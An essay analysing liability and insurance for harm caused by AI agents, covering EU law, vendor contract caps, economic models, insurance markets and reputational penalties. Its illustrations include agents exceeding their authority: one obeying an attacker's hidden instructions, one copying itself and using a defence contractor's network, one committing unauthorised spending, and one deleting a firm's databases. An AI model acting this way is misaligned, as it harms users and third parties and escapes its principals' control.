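Herbosch suggests a rule from medical malpractice law, where some courts set damages by multiplying the harm by the probability that the doctor's mistake caused it. Under this rule, the company in the first case would pay two-thirds of the loss instead of all of it, and the patient in the second case would recover a third. The company would pay for the risk it added in both cases, which helps victims with weak evidence and deployers facing strong evidence.

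These calculations assume that somebody has measured the two agents. Victims rarely can do this, and Herbosch warns that they bear the loss when they cannot prove causation. But Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the software. The same might apply to an agent that emails 40,000 people's bank details to a stranger.

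### Strangers who lose only money

Even a victim with good evidence may be unable to recover a purely financial loss, meaning money lost without injury to the victim or damage to their property. Many common-law systems bar strangers from recovering such losses in negligence.

In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case decided in 1972, workmen cut a power cable and stopped a steel factory's furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the metal that spoiled and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 profit it would have made on four more melts during the power cut.

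Suppose the freight company's agent disables a port's booking system for two days. Truck drivers who lose two days' work have no contract with the company and no damaged property, so under this rule they would probably recover nothing from it.

The economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, has a defensible purpose. One outage can cost thousands of businesses money, but some of that money goes to their rivals, so the businesses' combined claims could exceed the loss to society. When nobody gains the lost business, the rule leaves people who have no contract with the deployer to bear a real loss. Courts make exceptions, such as for some people who relied on professional advice, and the rule does not stop a user from suing under a contract.

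Society is even less likely to recover its costs through the courts. In the United States, a city generally cannot make a negligent firm reimburse the ordinary cost of sending police and ambulances.

### The new EU rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, and some victims will no longer need to prove fault. The Council of the European Union (2024) describes this as no-fault liability in the directive's introductory text. The directive covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

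It covers only damage suffered by human beings, not companies. An insurer or heir who takes over a person's claim may also sue.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if medically recognised |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the property is used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the data are used for work |
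| Leaked data that remain intact | Not as damage to data |
| Purely financial loss | No |
| A company's own losses | No |

The directive therefore protects consumers and individual third parties, but not business users. If the payroll agent leaks bank details, the client companies cannot claim under the directive for missed pay runs, and their employees cannot claim for the leak alone. Both may still have claims under other laws, including data-protection law, because the directive leaves those laws in place.

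Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts will presume a defect or a causal link in some cases. They must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the defendant can then try to disprove it.

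Two provisions matter especially for rare failures. An outsider's contribution to the damage, such as an attacker's hidden instructions, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. But the manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. A manufacturer could raise this defence if no test had ever produced the failure.

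A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it sells an agent under its own name, builds one for its own use, or substantially modifies an existing one and puts it into service. A firm that only runs another company's branded agent generally does not, and people seeking compensation from that firm must rely on national fault rules.

### Fines compared with revenue

Fines are the main way to make a firm pay for harm that gives no individual a legal claim. The EU's AI Act sets a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly revenue for banned uses of AI. For most other breaches, including breaches of deployers' duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The higher figure applies to large firms and the lower to small ones. The more consequential rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, according to Axios.

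California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Only large developers can be fined under it, up to $1 million per violation, so an ordinary deployer never pays one of these fines.

An AI firm with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a realistic size for a leading developer in 2026, would pay $1.5 billion for a 3% fine and $3.5 billion for a 7% fine. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would equal about ten minutes of its revenue. A small deployer with €20 million in revenue could be fined at most €600,000 for an ordinary breach of the AI Act.

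The maximum EU fines could make up most of a deployer's share of the costs, but actual fines can be lower, and both laws penalize breaches of duty rather than harm. If an agent causes enormous damage but its deployer has met every duty in the Act, the deployer can't be fined under it. Any fines that regulators do collect don't compensate users or third parties.

### Liability caps

Business users have to rely mainly on their contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement cover business customers, many of which are deployers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals, for whom the AI firm is the deployer.

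Each contract contains a liability cap, which is the most the AI firm will pay, and a list of losses it will not pay for. Each also contains an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the other.

| Terms | Liability cap | Excluded losses | Indemnities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees from the previous 12 months | Indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data | Anthropic covers intellectual-property claims; the customer covers claims about its inputs and prohibited uses |
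| OpenAI, business | Payments from the previous 12 months | Indirect losses, including lost profits | OpenAI covers intellectual-property claims; the customer covers claims about its applications, content and prohibited uses |
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | Damages of every kind | The user covers claims arising from use, including the agent's actions |
| OpenAI, consumer | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Business users cover claims arising from their use |

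These limits apply only as far as the law allows. OpenAI's business agreement lifts both the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, while Anthropic's business terms lift them only for indemnities. OpenAI accepts no liability for trial versions of its services. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, still lists the 12-month cap in OpenAI's business terms.

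Loyal Agents, a research project, surveyed the terms of four consumer AI products in 2026 and found that paid versions divide the risk in much the same way as free ones. Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf.

Deployers can put similar caps in their own contracts. Suppose a food wholesaler pays a software company $120,000 a year for a purchasing agent. One week the agent orders $1.5 million of fresh food that spoils unsold, and fails to order what customers want. The wholesaler loses another $3.5 million in profit. No rival makes those sales instead, so the social loss is at least the wholesaler's $5 million.

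If the contract excludes lost profits, the wholesaler cannot recover the $3.5 million. The cap then limits recovery on the other $1.5 million to $120,000, so the software company pays 2.4% of the loss and the wholesaler bears $4.88 million. If the software company paid its model's developer $30,000 that year, and their contract has the same kind of cap, it can recover at most $30,000, which would reduce its share of the loss to 1.8%.

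The cap stays at $120,000 however large the loss is. That is 24% of a $500,000 loss but only 0.24% of a $50 million loss, so the deployer pays the smallest share of the worst losses. A wholesaler that understood the risk could bargain for a higher cap, but few buyers can do this.

### When the victim signed nothing

A liability cap in the wholesaler's contract does not limit claims by people who didn't sign it. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), an article by PYMNTS, reports the view of the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz that contracts between businesses and their AI vendors do not bind consumers or regulators. Courts may also scrutinize a disclaimer by a firm that designed or controlled the agent. The EU directive forbids any contract term that limits the protection it gives injured people.

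Contracts can still determine who ultimately pays. Suppose a deployer builds an agent on OpenAI's model, the agent injures a stranger, and the stranger wins $2 million from OpenAI. The business agreement requires the deployer to cover claims related to its own application, and the agreement's liability cap does not apply to that obligation, so the deployer could owe OpenAI the full $2 million. OpenAI promises to cover the deployer only for intellectual-property claims, so that promise would not help if the stranger sued the deployer first.

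Standard terms therefore reduce what a deployer pays when its agent harms users, but can increase what it pays when the agent harms third parties. Consumers can face the same liability to third parties' claims as deployers. As written, the terms could require someone whose Claude agent damages a stranger's computer system to pay Anthropic whatever the stranger wins from the company.

### Developer or deployer

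Economists disagree about which of the two firms should pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, models this choice for harm to third parties. The paper's "operator", the person or firm that decides whether to act on an AI's advice, is the deployer here.

The deployer can take a safe action that earns nothing or a risky one that earns V. Conditions are bad with probability q, in which case the risky action does harm H to third parties and damages the deployer's reputation by d. The AI advises whether to take the risky action. With probability p, its advice rests on sound information and is correct; otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. The deployer can pay k to check the advice, and the check exposes unsound advice with probability m.

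The paper illustrates the model with V and d equal to 4, H equal to 20, q equal to 0.3, m equal to 0.8 and k equal to 0.2. Suppose p is 0.6 and the AI advises going ahead. There is still about a 10% chance that conditions are bad. The deployer's expected profit, before the price of the AI, is then:

| Who pays for the harm | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deployer | 1.7 | 2.3 |
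| Developer | 3.6 | 2.7 |

When a deployer has to pay for the harm, it checks the advice, which lowers the expected harm from 1.9 to 0.4. It doesn't check if it can leave the developer to pay, because checking costs money and sometimes leads it to turn down a profitable action. Deployer liability gives the right incentives to check and to act because the deployer then takes everyone's losses into account as well as its own.

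Deployer liability gives both the developer and the deployer the right incentives only if buyers can observe how accurate the AI is, the deployer can afford full damages, and courts award them. Buyers will pay for accuracy they can observe, but if they cannot observe it, the developer cannot charge more for improving it. A developer that is also free of liability then spends nothing on accuracy.

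When accuracy is hidden, the better liability rule depends on how accurate the AI already is. With the paper's figures, if the AI starts at 60% accuracy, total profit after paying for all harm is 1.43 under deployer liability and 1.38 under developer liability. If it starts at 80%, developer liability does better, with 2.19 compared to 2.04 under deployer liability. Checking adds less as the AI improves, and above about 89% accuracy even a liable deployer stops checking. Deployer liability then has no benefit, but developer liability still leads to better accuracy.

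A deployer whose agent does well every day is in a similar position. The deployer has little reason to check the agent and cannot easily observe what it would do in a rare situation, so the model tends to support developer liability. However, the model assumes that the AI is equally accurate in all situations, so it cannot represent an agent that is excellent in daily work and poor in a crisis.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer pays only if the deployer checked. In their model, the deployer then checks too much, sometimes only to make the developer pay. Splitting the damages weakens both firms' incentives somewhat, so the best split depends on whether checking or accuracy matters more.

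Herbosch also favors developer liability, but for different reasons. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and hardly anyone else can find or fix a defect in an opaque system. Because they can usually prevent harm most cheaply, Herbosch would hold them strictly liable when poor training data make an agent perform badly. But the more a deployer or user understands about the risk, the more of the loss Herbosch would have them bear. For example, a doctor who knowingly relies on an error-prone tool should be liable for the result.

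This seems the better starting point for rare failures inside the model, while the deployer should answer for the permissions it grants and the filters it installs. Courts have no fixed formula for dividing liability this way. AB 316 lets each defendant present evidence of the others' fault. Under the EU directive, a victim can claim the whole loss from any liable firm, which may then seek a contribution from the others. PYMNTS reports that in a US case about hiring software, a court let discrimination claims proceed directly against the vendor, Workday, on the theory that its tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it.

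Contracts can also undo much of the effect of developer liability. If the law makes OpenAI pay an injured third party and an indemnity makes the deployer reimburse OpenAI, OpenAI loses most of its incentive to prevent the harm. The EU directive protects the injured person from such terms but mostly leaves the firms to settle between themselves who pays, under national law.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

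All these rules assume that a victim can trace the harmful act to a person or company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the difficulty of doing so the problem of thin identity, and illustrate it with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection.

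By then some of the agents no longer exist. Each surviving service reports that it stayed within its instructions, and nobody claims ownership of the agent that approved the connection. In such a case, every deployer could have almost no chance of paying damages, or the one person investigators can find could have to pay for something he neither chose nor understood.

Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log, its record of instructions and actions, to find where the agent departed from what the user authorised. In one case from 2026, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he had not authorised it to spend. He still paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

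Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by identifiable people, whose every official act would carry a digital certificate. This would work well for contracts and payments, but it would help less with an agent that enters a system using a stolen password, because the agent wouldn't need a certificate to get in.

Logs would help more in that case, but the firms that a victim might sue usually hold them. The EU directive's presumption against defendants that fail to disclose evidence gives these firms a reason to hand over the logs they have, but much less reason to keep logs, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal.

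## Losses larger than the firm can pay, and what insurance covers

A patient whose records leaked could trace the leak to the billing company, prove fault, win in court and still collect very little, because the company doesn't have the money. A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could order. This affects the firm's choices before any trial, because a firm that can lose only what it owns has no financial reason to worry about damages beyond that amount.

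### Shavell's model of the judgment-proof problem

The standard model is from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything. If an injurer has assets W and could cause a larger loss L, then, leaving aside any dislike of risk, it chooses its level of care x to minimise:

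x + p(x)·W

Here x is also the cost of that care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident. L would have to replace W for everyone's losses to count.

An injurer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause makes two kinds of mistake. First, it takes part in activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile. In Shavell's example, an electric company builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses because the company has only $100 million to lose. Second, it takes too little care in the activities it takes part in. A deployer makes the first mistake by giving an agent a job that no current agent should have, and the second by choosing the worse agent or checking it too little.

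The liability rule affects how much care injurers take. Under strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care, and care rises gradually with wealth. Under negligence, a careful injurer owes nothing, so care brings a larger reward and poorer injurers find it worthwhile.

In the earlier accident example, moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability of a loss of 100 from 15% to 10%. Under strict liability, care saves the injurer 5% of its assets on average, so care is worthwhile only if its assets exceed 60. That threshold falls to 20 under negligence, because care removes the 15% chance of losing everything. The negligence result holds only if courts can recognise a careless choice of agent.

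Shavell also finds that such firms buy too little insurance. If the injurer with $30,000 insured itself for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear. An injurer that is indifferent to risk therefore buys no insurance, and one that dislikes risk buys none if its assets are low enough.

Many firms buy liability insurance anyway, partly because their customers insist on it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that businesses routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they are insured.

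### A ceiling on the deployer's share

Suppose the law worked perfectly, so that every failure came to light and every victim won full damages. A deployer would still pay no more than it had, which puts a ceiling on its share:

s ≤ W/L

The ceiling applies to costs of every kind if W counts everything the owners could lose, including future profits. Fines and lost customers cannot raise the share above the ceiling, because those losses come out of the same wealth as damages.

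The table gives the ceiling for three firms. "None" means that the firm could bear the whole loss.

| What the firm could lose | $10 million loss | $1 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start-up: $5 million | 50% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Mid-sized firm: $500 million | None | 50% | 0.05% |
| Frontier developer, by market value: $1.5 trillion | None | None | None |
| Frontier developer, by cash recently raised: $107 billion | None | None | 11% |

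The frontier developer, a firm that trains the most advanced models, is Anthropic. It went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

Market value greatly overstates what the company could pay, because it depends on the profits that investors expect, and a trillion-dollar disaster would wipe out many of those profits. The $107 billion that Anthropic raised from the offering and a private placement is a closer estimate (*Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, The Korea Times, 2026). But that money must also help cover $895.4 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure, about $70 billion of which is due within a year (*Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, News, 2026).

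A firm's market value still affects incentives, because its owners lose money when it falls, even though the fall compensates nobody. Anthropic's chief executive and six co-founders hold stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, so they could lose a great deal in a disaster even if its victims recovered only a tenth of their losses.

Most deployers are much closer to the first two rows. For them, the ceiling has a surprising consequence when combined with the break-even share. A deployer chooses the careful agent A only if its share is above g/(f·Δq·L). If its share is W/L, the loss cancels out, and the condition becomes:

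W > g / (f·Δq)

For the billing company, the right-hand side is $200,000 / (0.01 × 0.2), so even perfect liability would lead it to choose A only if its assets exceeded $100 million. With less than that, it chooses B whether a leak would cost society $500 million or $500 billion. If the dangerous email came once in a thousand years instead of once a century, the threshold would be $1 billion.

A rich company can also put itself in the start-up's position by running its agent through a subsidiary that owns very little. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay, but not routinely.

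### How insurance changes the share

Insurance moves the loss from the deployer to the insurer. The loss then affects the deployer only through its premiums, its policy's conditions, and any part the policy doesn't cover. The deployer's incentive to be careful depends on how much of its conduct the insurer can observe.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person expects to pay $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. If the person lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, an insurer that sees the improvement can cut the premium by $500, whereas an uninsured person would save only $100 in expected payments. If the insurer can't see the improvement, the premium stays the same, and the person has less reason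 to make the effort than without insurance.

Now suppose the billing company has $25 million, which limits its share of a $500 million leak to 5%. Uninsured, it chooses B, as before. If an insurer tests both agents and prices them accurately, the company's choice depends on how much cover it buys:

| Cover | Extra premium for B, per year | Extra risk to the company's own assets, per year | Total, compared with B's $200,000 gain | Choice |
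|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | B |
| $50 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | B |
| $100 million | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | A |

Accurately priced cover works like extra wealth, and the company chooses A once its assets and cover together exceed $100 million. (The table ignores the small amount by which premiums reduce the company's assets.)

If the insurer charged the same premium for both agents, the company would choose B at every level of cover. It would also have less reason to prevent smaller leaks. Without insurance, it would pay all of a $20 million loss, but with $50 million of cover it would pay only the deductible, the first part of a claim, which falls on the policyholder. Shavell's 1986 article describes a utility worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy. The utility might skip safety inspections that don't affect its premium, although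 it would have paid for them if its own $200 million had been at risk.

### What insurers covered in late 2026

Most cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning that it comes from ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an industry report from July 2026, puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category, according to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, attributes a similar figure to the insurance broker Aon, some of whose staff helped write the industry report. The industry report's lead organisation, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance and so benefits when firms worry about their old policies.

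Silent cover may pay nothing when a firm makes a claim. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. Insurers usually write cyber policies with an intruder in mind, but this agent was using valid credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that such a case may involve no insured event, and that the problem grows as firms give agents more autonomy.

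When an agent attacks another business, the victim may be better insured than the deployer. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access to the victim's systems regardless of who or what gained it. The deployer's cyber policy does not automatically cover an attack on somebody else, and its policy for professional mistakes generally pays only if the deployer committed a wrongful act. The victim's insurer would bear the loss unless it could recover the money from the deployer.

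Insurers are also preparing to exclude harm from AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to the National Law Review, the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from a general liability policy. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from a firm's products and completed work. By July the office was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

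By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states but had made only limited use of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. AIG, for example, has secured the right to exclude AI but has no current plans to do so. W.R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion covering any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a deployer could lose cover because a plaintiff's complaint mentioned AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that it would advise clients to look elsewhere for cover if an insurer imposed AI exclusions.

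An insurance exclusion can make a wealthy deployer more careful, because its own assets are again at risk. If the deployer is a start-up with few assets, the exclusion mostly leaves victims unpaid. It might also lead the start-up not to use the agent at all, which would be good only if the agent does more harm than good.

The market for AI-specific insurance is small. Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. AIUC also offers up to $50 million, and the specialist insurer Armilla up to $25 million. OpenAI has reportedly arranged cover of up to $300 million. If premiums reflected the agent's behaviour, a $50 million policy would raise the start-up's ceiling for a $1 billion loss from 0.5% to 5.5%, and the mid-sized firm's from 50% to 55%. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest AI companies would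 buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

An ordinary policy can cap AI claims far below its overall limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of $5 million in cyber cover that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim.

Newer policies address agents directly. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized US businesses cover for agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval, expose data or produce unsafe output, the National Law Review reports. The cover can include third parties' claims for bodily injury and property damage. But other AI policies cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and some exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. That exclusion, read literally, could apply to any large language model.

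Specialist insurers also refuse to cover some uses. Newsmax reported in March 2026 that Armilla avoids anything related to medical diagnosis and applications focused on mental health. A firm that offers a counselling agent may therefore have only its own assets to pay claims. An insurer might cover the phone company's support agent for questions about bills, but dispute a claim involving a suicidal customer because crisis support was never the agent's declared purpose.

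### Thousands of claims at once

Insurers can pay for disasters because their customers seldom have them in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million, and almost never has to pay more than $200 million. If all 1,000 deployers use the same model and a single defect would make them fail together, the expected cost is still $100 million a year, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of owing nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

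An Aon executive told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims caused by a single AI provider's mistake. Deployers increase the risk of related claims when they copy each other's choice of agent. An insurer would have to charge them for the capital it holds in reserve as well as for the average loss, or else limit what it pays.

Some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers. Under other policies, the payout could depend on how the contract counts events. Stewarts points out that thousands of actions by agents might count as one event or as many separate attacks. One event would mean one deductible but also one limit on the payout, while with thousands of events, every loss could fall below its own deductible and the insurer would pay nothing.

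The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and that a breach at one company does not automatically spread to every other company using the same software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the AI market could develop faster, with insurers offering coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinated on incident data, standards and monitoring. It adds that catastrophes such as loss of control would still need separate arrangements.

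### Anthropic's warning to investors

According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns in its S-1, the registration statement for its share offering, that its existing insurance may be insufficient for harm arising from misuse of its models or from the models' own behaviour. It adds that a catastrophic incident may exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry.

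In the filing, the company also says its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims arising from agents' actions, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It is unclear whether the law will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, and when those actions will bind the business that deployed the agent.

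These passages are weak evidence about how likely such losses are. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing covers risks, but the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of them. The passages are better evidence about insurance, because there the filing agrees with brokers and insurers. According to CSIS, Anthropic has already had to pay one large claim, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, from its own balance sheet.

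### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that will pay for an agent's failures has a reason to inspect the agent first. Armilla tests models for vulnerabilities and checks how the client manages risk before it agrees to cover them. AIUC requires certification under its own standard for agents, with outside evaluations every quarter. The billing company might never pay for such tests on its own, but it would have to pass them to get insurance.

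Insurers can also learn from failures that an individual deployer never sees. An insurer covering all 1,000 users of agent B in the earlier example would pay for about two extra failures a year.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' oversight outweighs the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout, who works at AIUC, finds that this oversight has the greatest potential where firms had poor incentives to begin with, especially for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers. In an article for LawAI, a research institute, Trout compares this with fire insurance. Fireproofing one house also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house saved.

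Cyber insurers, however, largely failed to improve security, according to a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS describes. They competed on price and breadth of coverage, required little of policyholders, enforced their requirements unevenly and routinely reimbursed ransom payments. An AI insurer that charges more for agent B could likewise lose the billing company to a rival that does not ask which agent the company uses.

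Insurers often can't see how their clients use AI. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, respondents said that they collected little data on it and that it was not always clear whether a client used AI at all. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, because developers had restricted access to some of them and the public benchmarks were saturated. The evidence may also be poor after a failure. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary Li, describes thin records and agents that do not behave the same way twice.

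Rare failures are also hard to price because a test can measure how often each agent obeys a hidden instruction, but not how often such emails get past the company's filters. If one gets through once a century, the fair difference in premium between A and B on $100 million of cover is $200,000 a year. An insurer that wrongly assumed once in a thousand years would offer a discount of only $20,000 a year for choosing A.

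Insurers therefore seem most likely to help firms choose better agents where they can stage the failure cheaply and see many similar claims. Security breaches come closest to meeting both conditions. A crisis involving a suicidal user is harder to stage convincingly, and Armilla's refusal to cover mental health applications suggests at least one insurer would rather avoid the risk than inspect it. Trout doubts that the market will produce a suitable insurer for frontier developers by default, and favours a carefully designed insurance mandate.

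### The nuclear precedent for a public backstop

Governments sometimes cover the largest losses when private insurers won't. The closest US precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. Congress has since extended it to 2065.

The act divides losses into layers. Since January 2024 each nuclear site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes to the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor under limits set in 2023. With 95 reactors, the two layers together provide about $15.5 billion. The industry isn't liable for losses above that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to deal with them.

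Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor causes $100 billion of harm to the public. The plant's owner pays $158 million, about 0.16% of the total, and loses its plant. Its insurer and the other reactor owners pay about another 15%. Victims and taxpayers bear the remaining 84% or so.

The cap amounts to a subsidy, because owners do not have to insure against losses above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated its value in 1990 at about $22 million a year per reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000. The estimates differ so much partly because they depend on the probability of accidents that have hardly ever happened. Anyone valuing a similar cap for AI would have even less evidence to use.

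*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions, according to CSIS. If the fund held $30 billion, the two layers would cover about 3% of a $1 trillion loss. The fund would give developers a reason to watch each other, since each would have to pay for the others' disasters. But a promise of public money above it could make them less careful about the largest losses. The same report warns that the US backstop for terrorism insurance works in practice as a subsidy, and cites evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

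CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop but wait for better loss data before putting it into effect. Copying the nuclear scheme directly would be difficult because regulators know where every reactor is and one agency supervises them all, whereas businesses have built the same few AI models into millions of processes across the economy. The law would have to define in advance which failures count as one catastrophe. The drug company Merck spent years in court over a similar question, after its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack.

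## Lost customers and investors as a cost to the deployer

A deployer that owes almost nothing in court can still lose its customers. In the earlier example, a food wholesaler lost $5 million through its purchasing agent and could recover only $120,000 from the software company that supplied it. But the wholesaler can stop paying its yearly fee of $120,000. If 30 other clients on the same terms hear what happened and leave too, and half of each fee is profit, the software company loses about $1.9 million in profit a year, which adds up to more than the wholesaler's loss within three years.

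Customers can leave a deployer without proving fault or causation, and a liability cap does not limit what the deployer loses when they do. Staff can resign or ask for higher pay, and investors can withhold money or demand better terms. If all of them react this way, deployers bear far more of the cost of a failure than the law makes them pay, and sometimes their losses exceed the harm itself.

### How a failure changes what customers expect

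Suppose a hospital believes that a sound billing company leaks records about once in 500 years and a sloppy one about once in 20. It sees a 10% chance that its current billing company is sloppy, so it puts the risk of a leak at 0.7% a year. After a leak, it should raise the chance of sloppiness to 74% and the yearly risk to 3.7%. If each leak costs the hospital $2 million, staying with the company costs an average of about $61,000 a year more than moving to a rival with a clean record. The billing company must cut its price by that much or lose the contract.

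If the leak hurts only patients and costs the hospital nothing, the hospital has no financial reason to leave, even if it reaches the same conclusion about the company. Harmed strangers have no contract to cancel, and customers may expect the same service as before. On this theory, the reputational penalty should be large when the victims are customers and small when they are strangers. The prediction could fail because people sometimes boycott a firm out of disgust at what it did to someone else.

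### Forty penalties in British finance

Economists usually test this with an event study, which compares a company's share price after bad news with what it would otherwise have been. The abnormal return on a given day is:

AR = R − (α + β·R_m)

Here R is the return on the company's shares and R_m is the return on the market. The constants α and β come from the company's past trading and describe how its shares normally move with the market. If they usually move one for one, and on the day of the news the market rises 1% while the company falls 2%, the abnormal return is −3%. Subtracting the fines and compensation investors expect the company to pay leaves an estimate of the reputational loss.

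That subtraction is difficult in the United States, where news of an investigation, the charges, the fine and the private lawsuits can come out over several years. It was easier in Britain until about 2011, because financial regulators there announced a case only once, when it was finished, and named the fine in the same announcement. Investors there also hardly ever sued afterwards.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used this to study penalties announced between 2001 and 2011. They started with 341 cases, kept the 83 that involved listed companies, and removed those in which the news had leaked or something else might have moved the share price. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the company had harmed customers or investors, for example by mis-selling mortgage products. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, for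 example through weak controls on money laundering.

| Average, as % of the company's market value | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31 | None |

The small rise in the third-party cases is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper's main result is that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, and about five times the fines and compensation combined.

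The size of the customer effect is less certain than the difference between the groups. When Armour and colleagues put back 40 of the cases they had removed, the average fall in the customer cases shrank to 1.32% and was no longer statistically significant in one of their two tests. The third-party figure stayed close to zero throughout.

Shareholders' losses were not larger where the misconduct had clearly raised profits. They should have been if shareholders were only reacting to the loss of profits from a practice that had to stop.

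According to a VoxEU column on the study, penalties should be much greater when third parties are the victims. But in these 40 cases, regulators penalized companies less for harming third parties (0.19% of company value on average) than for harming customers or investors (0.31%).

### Pollution and fraud

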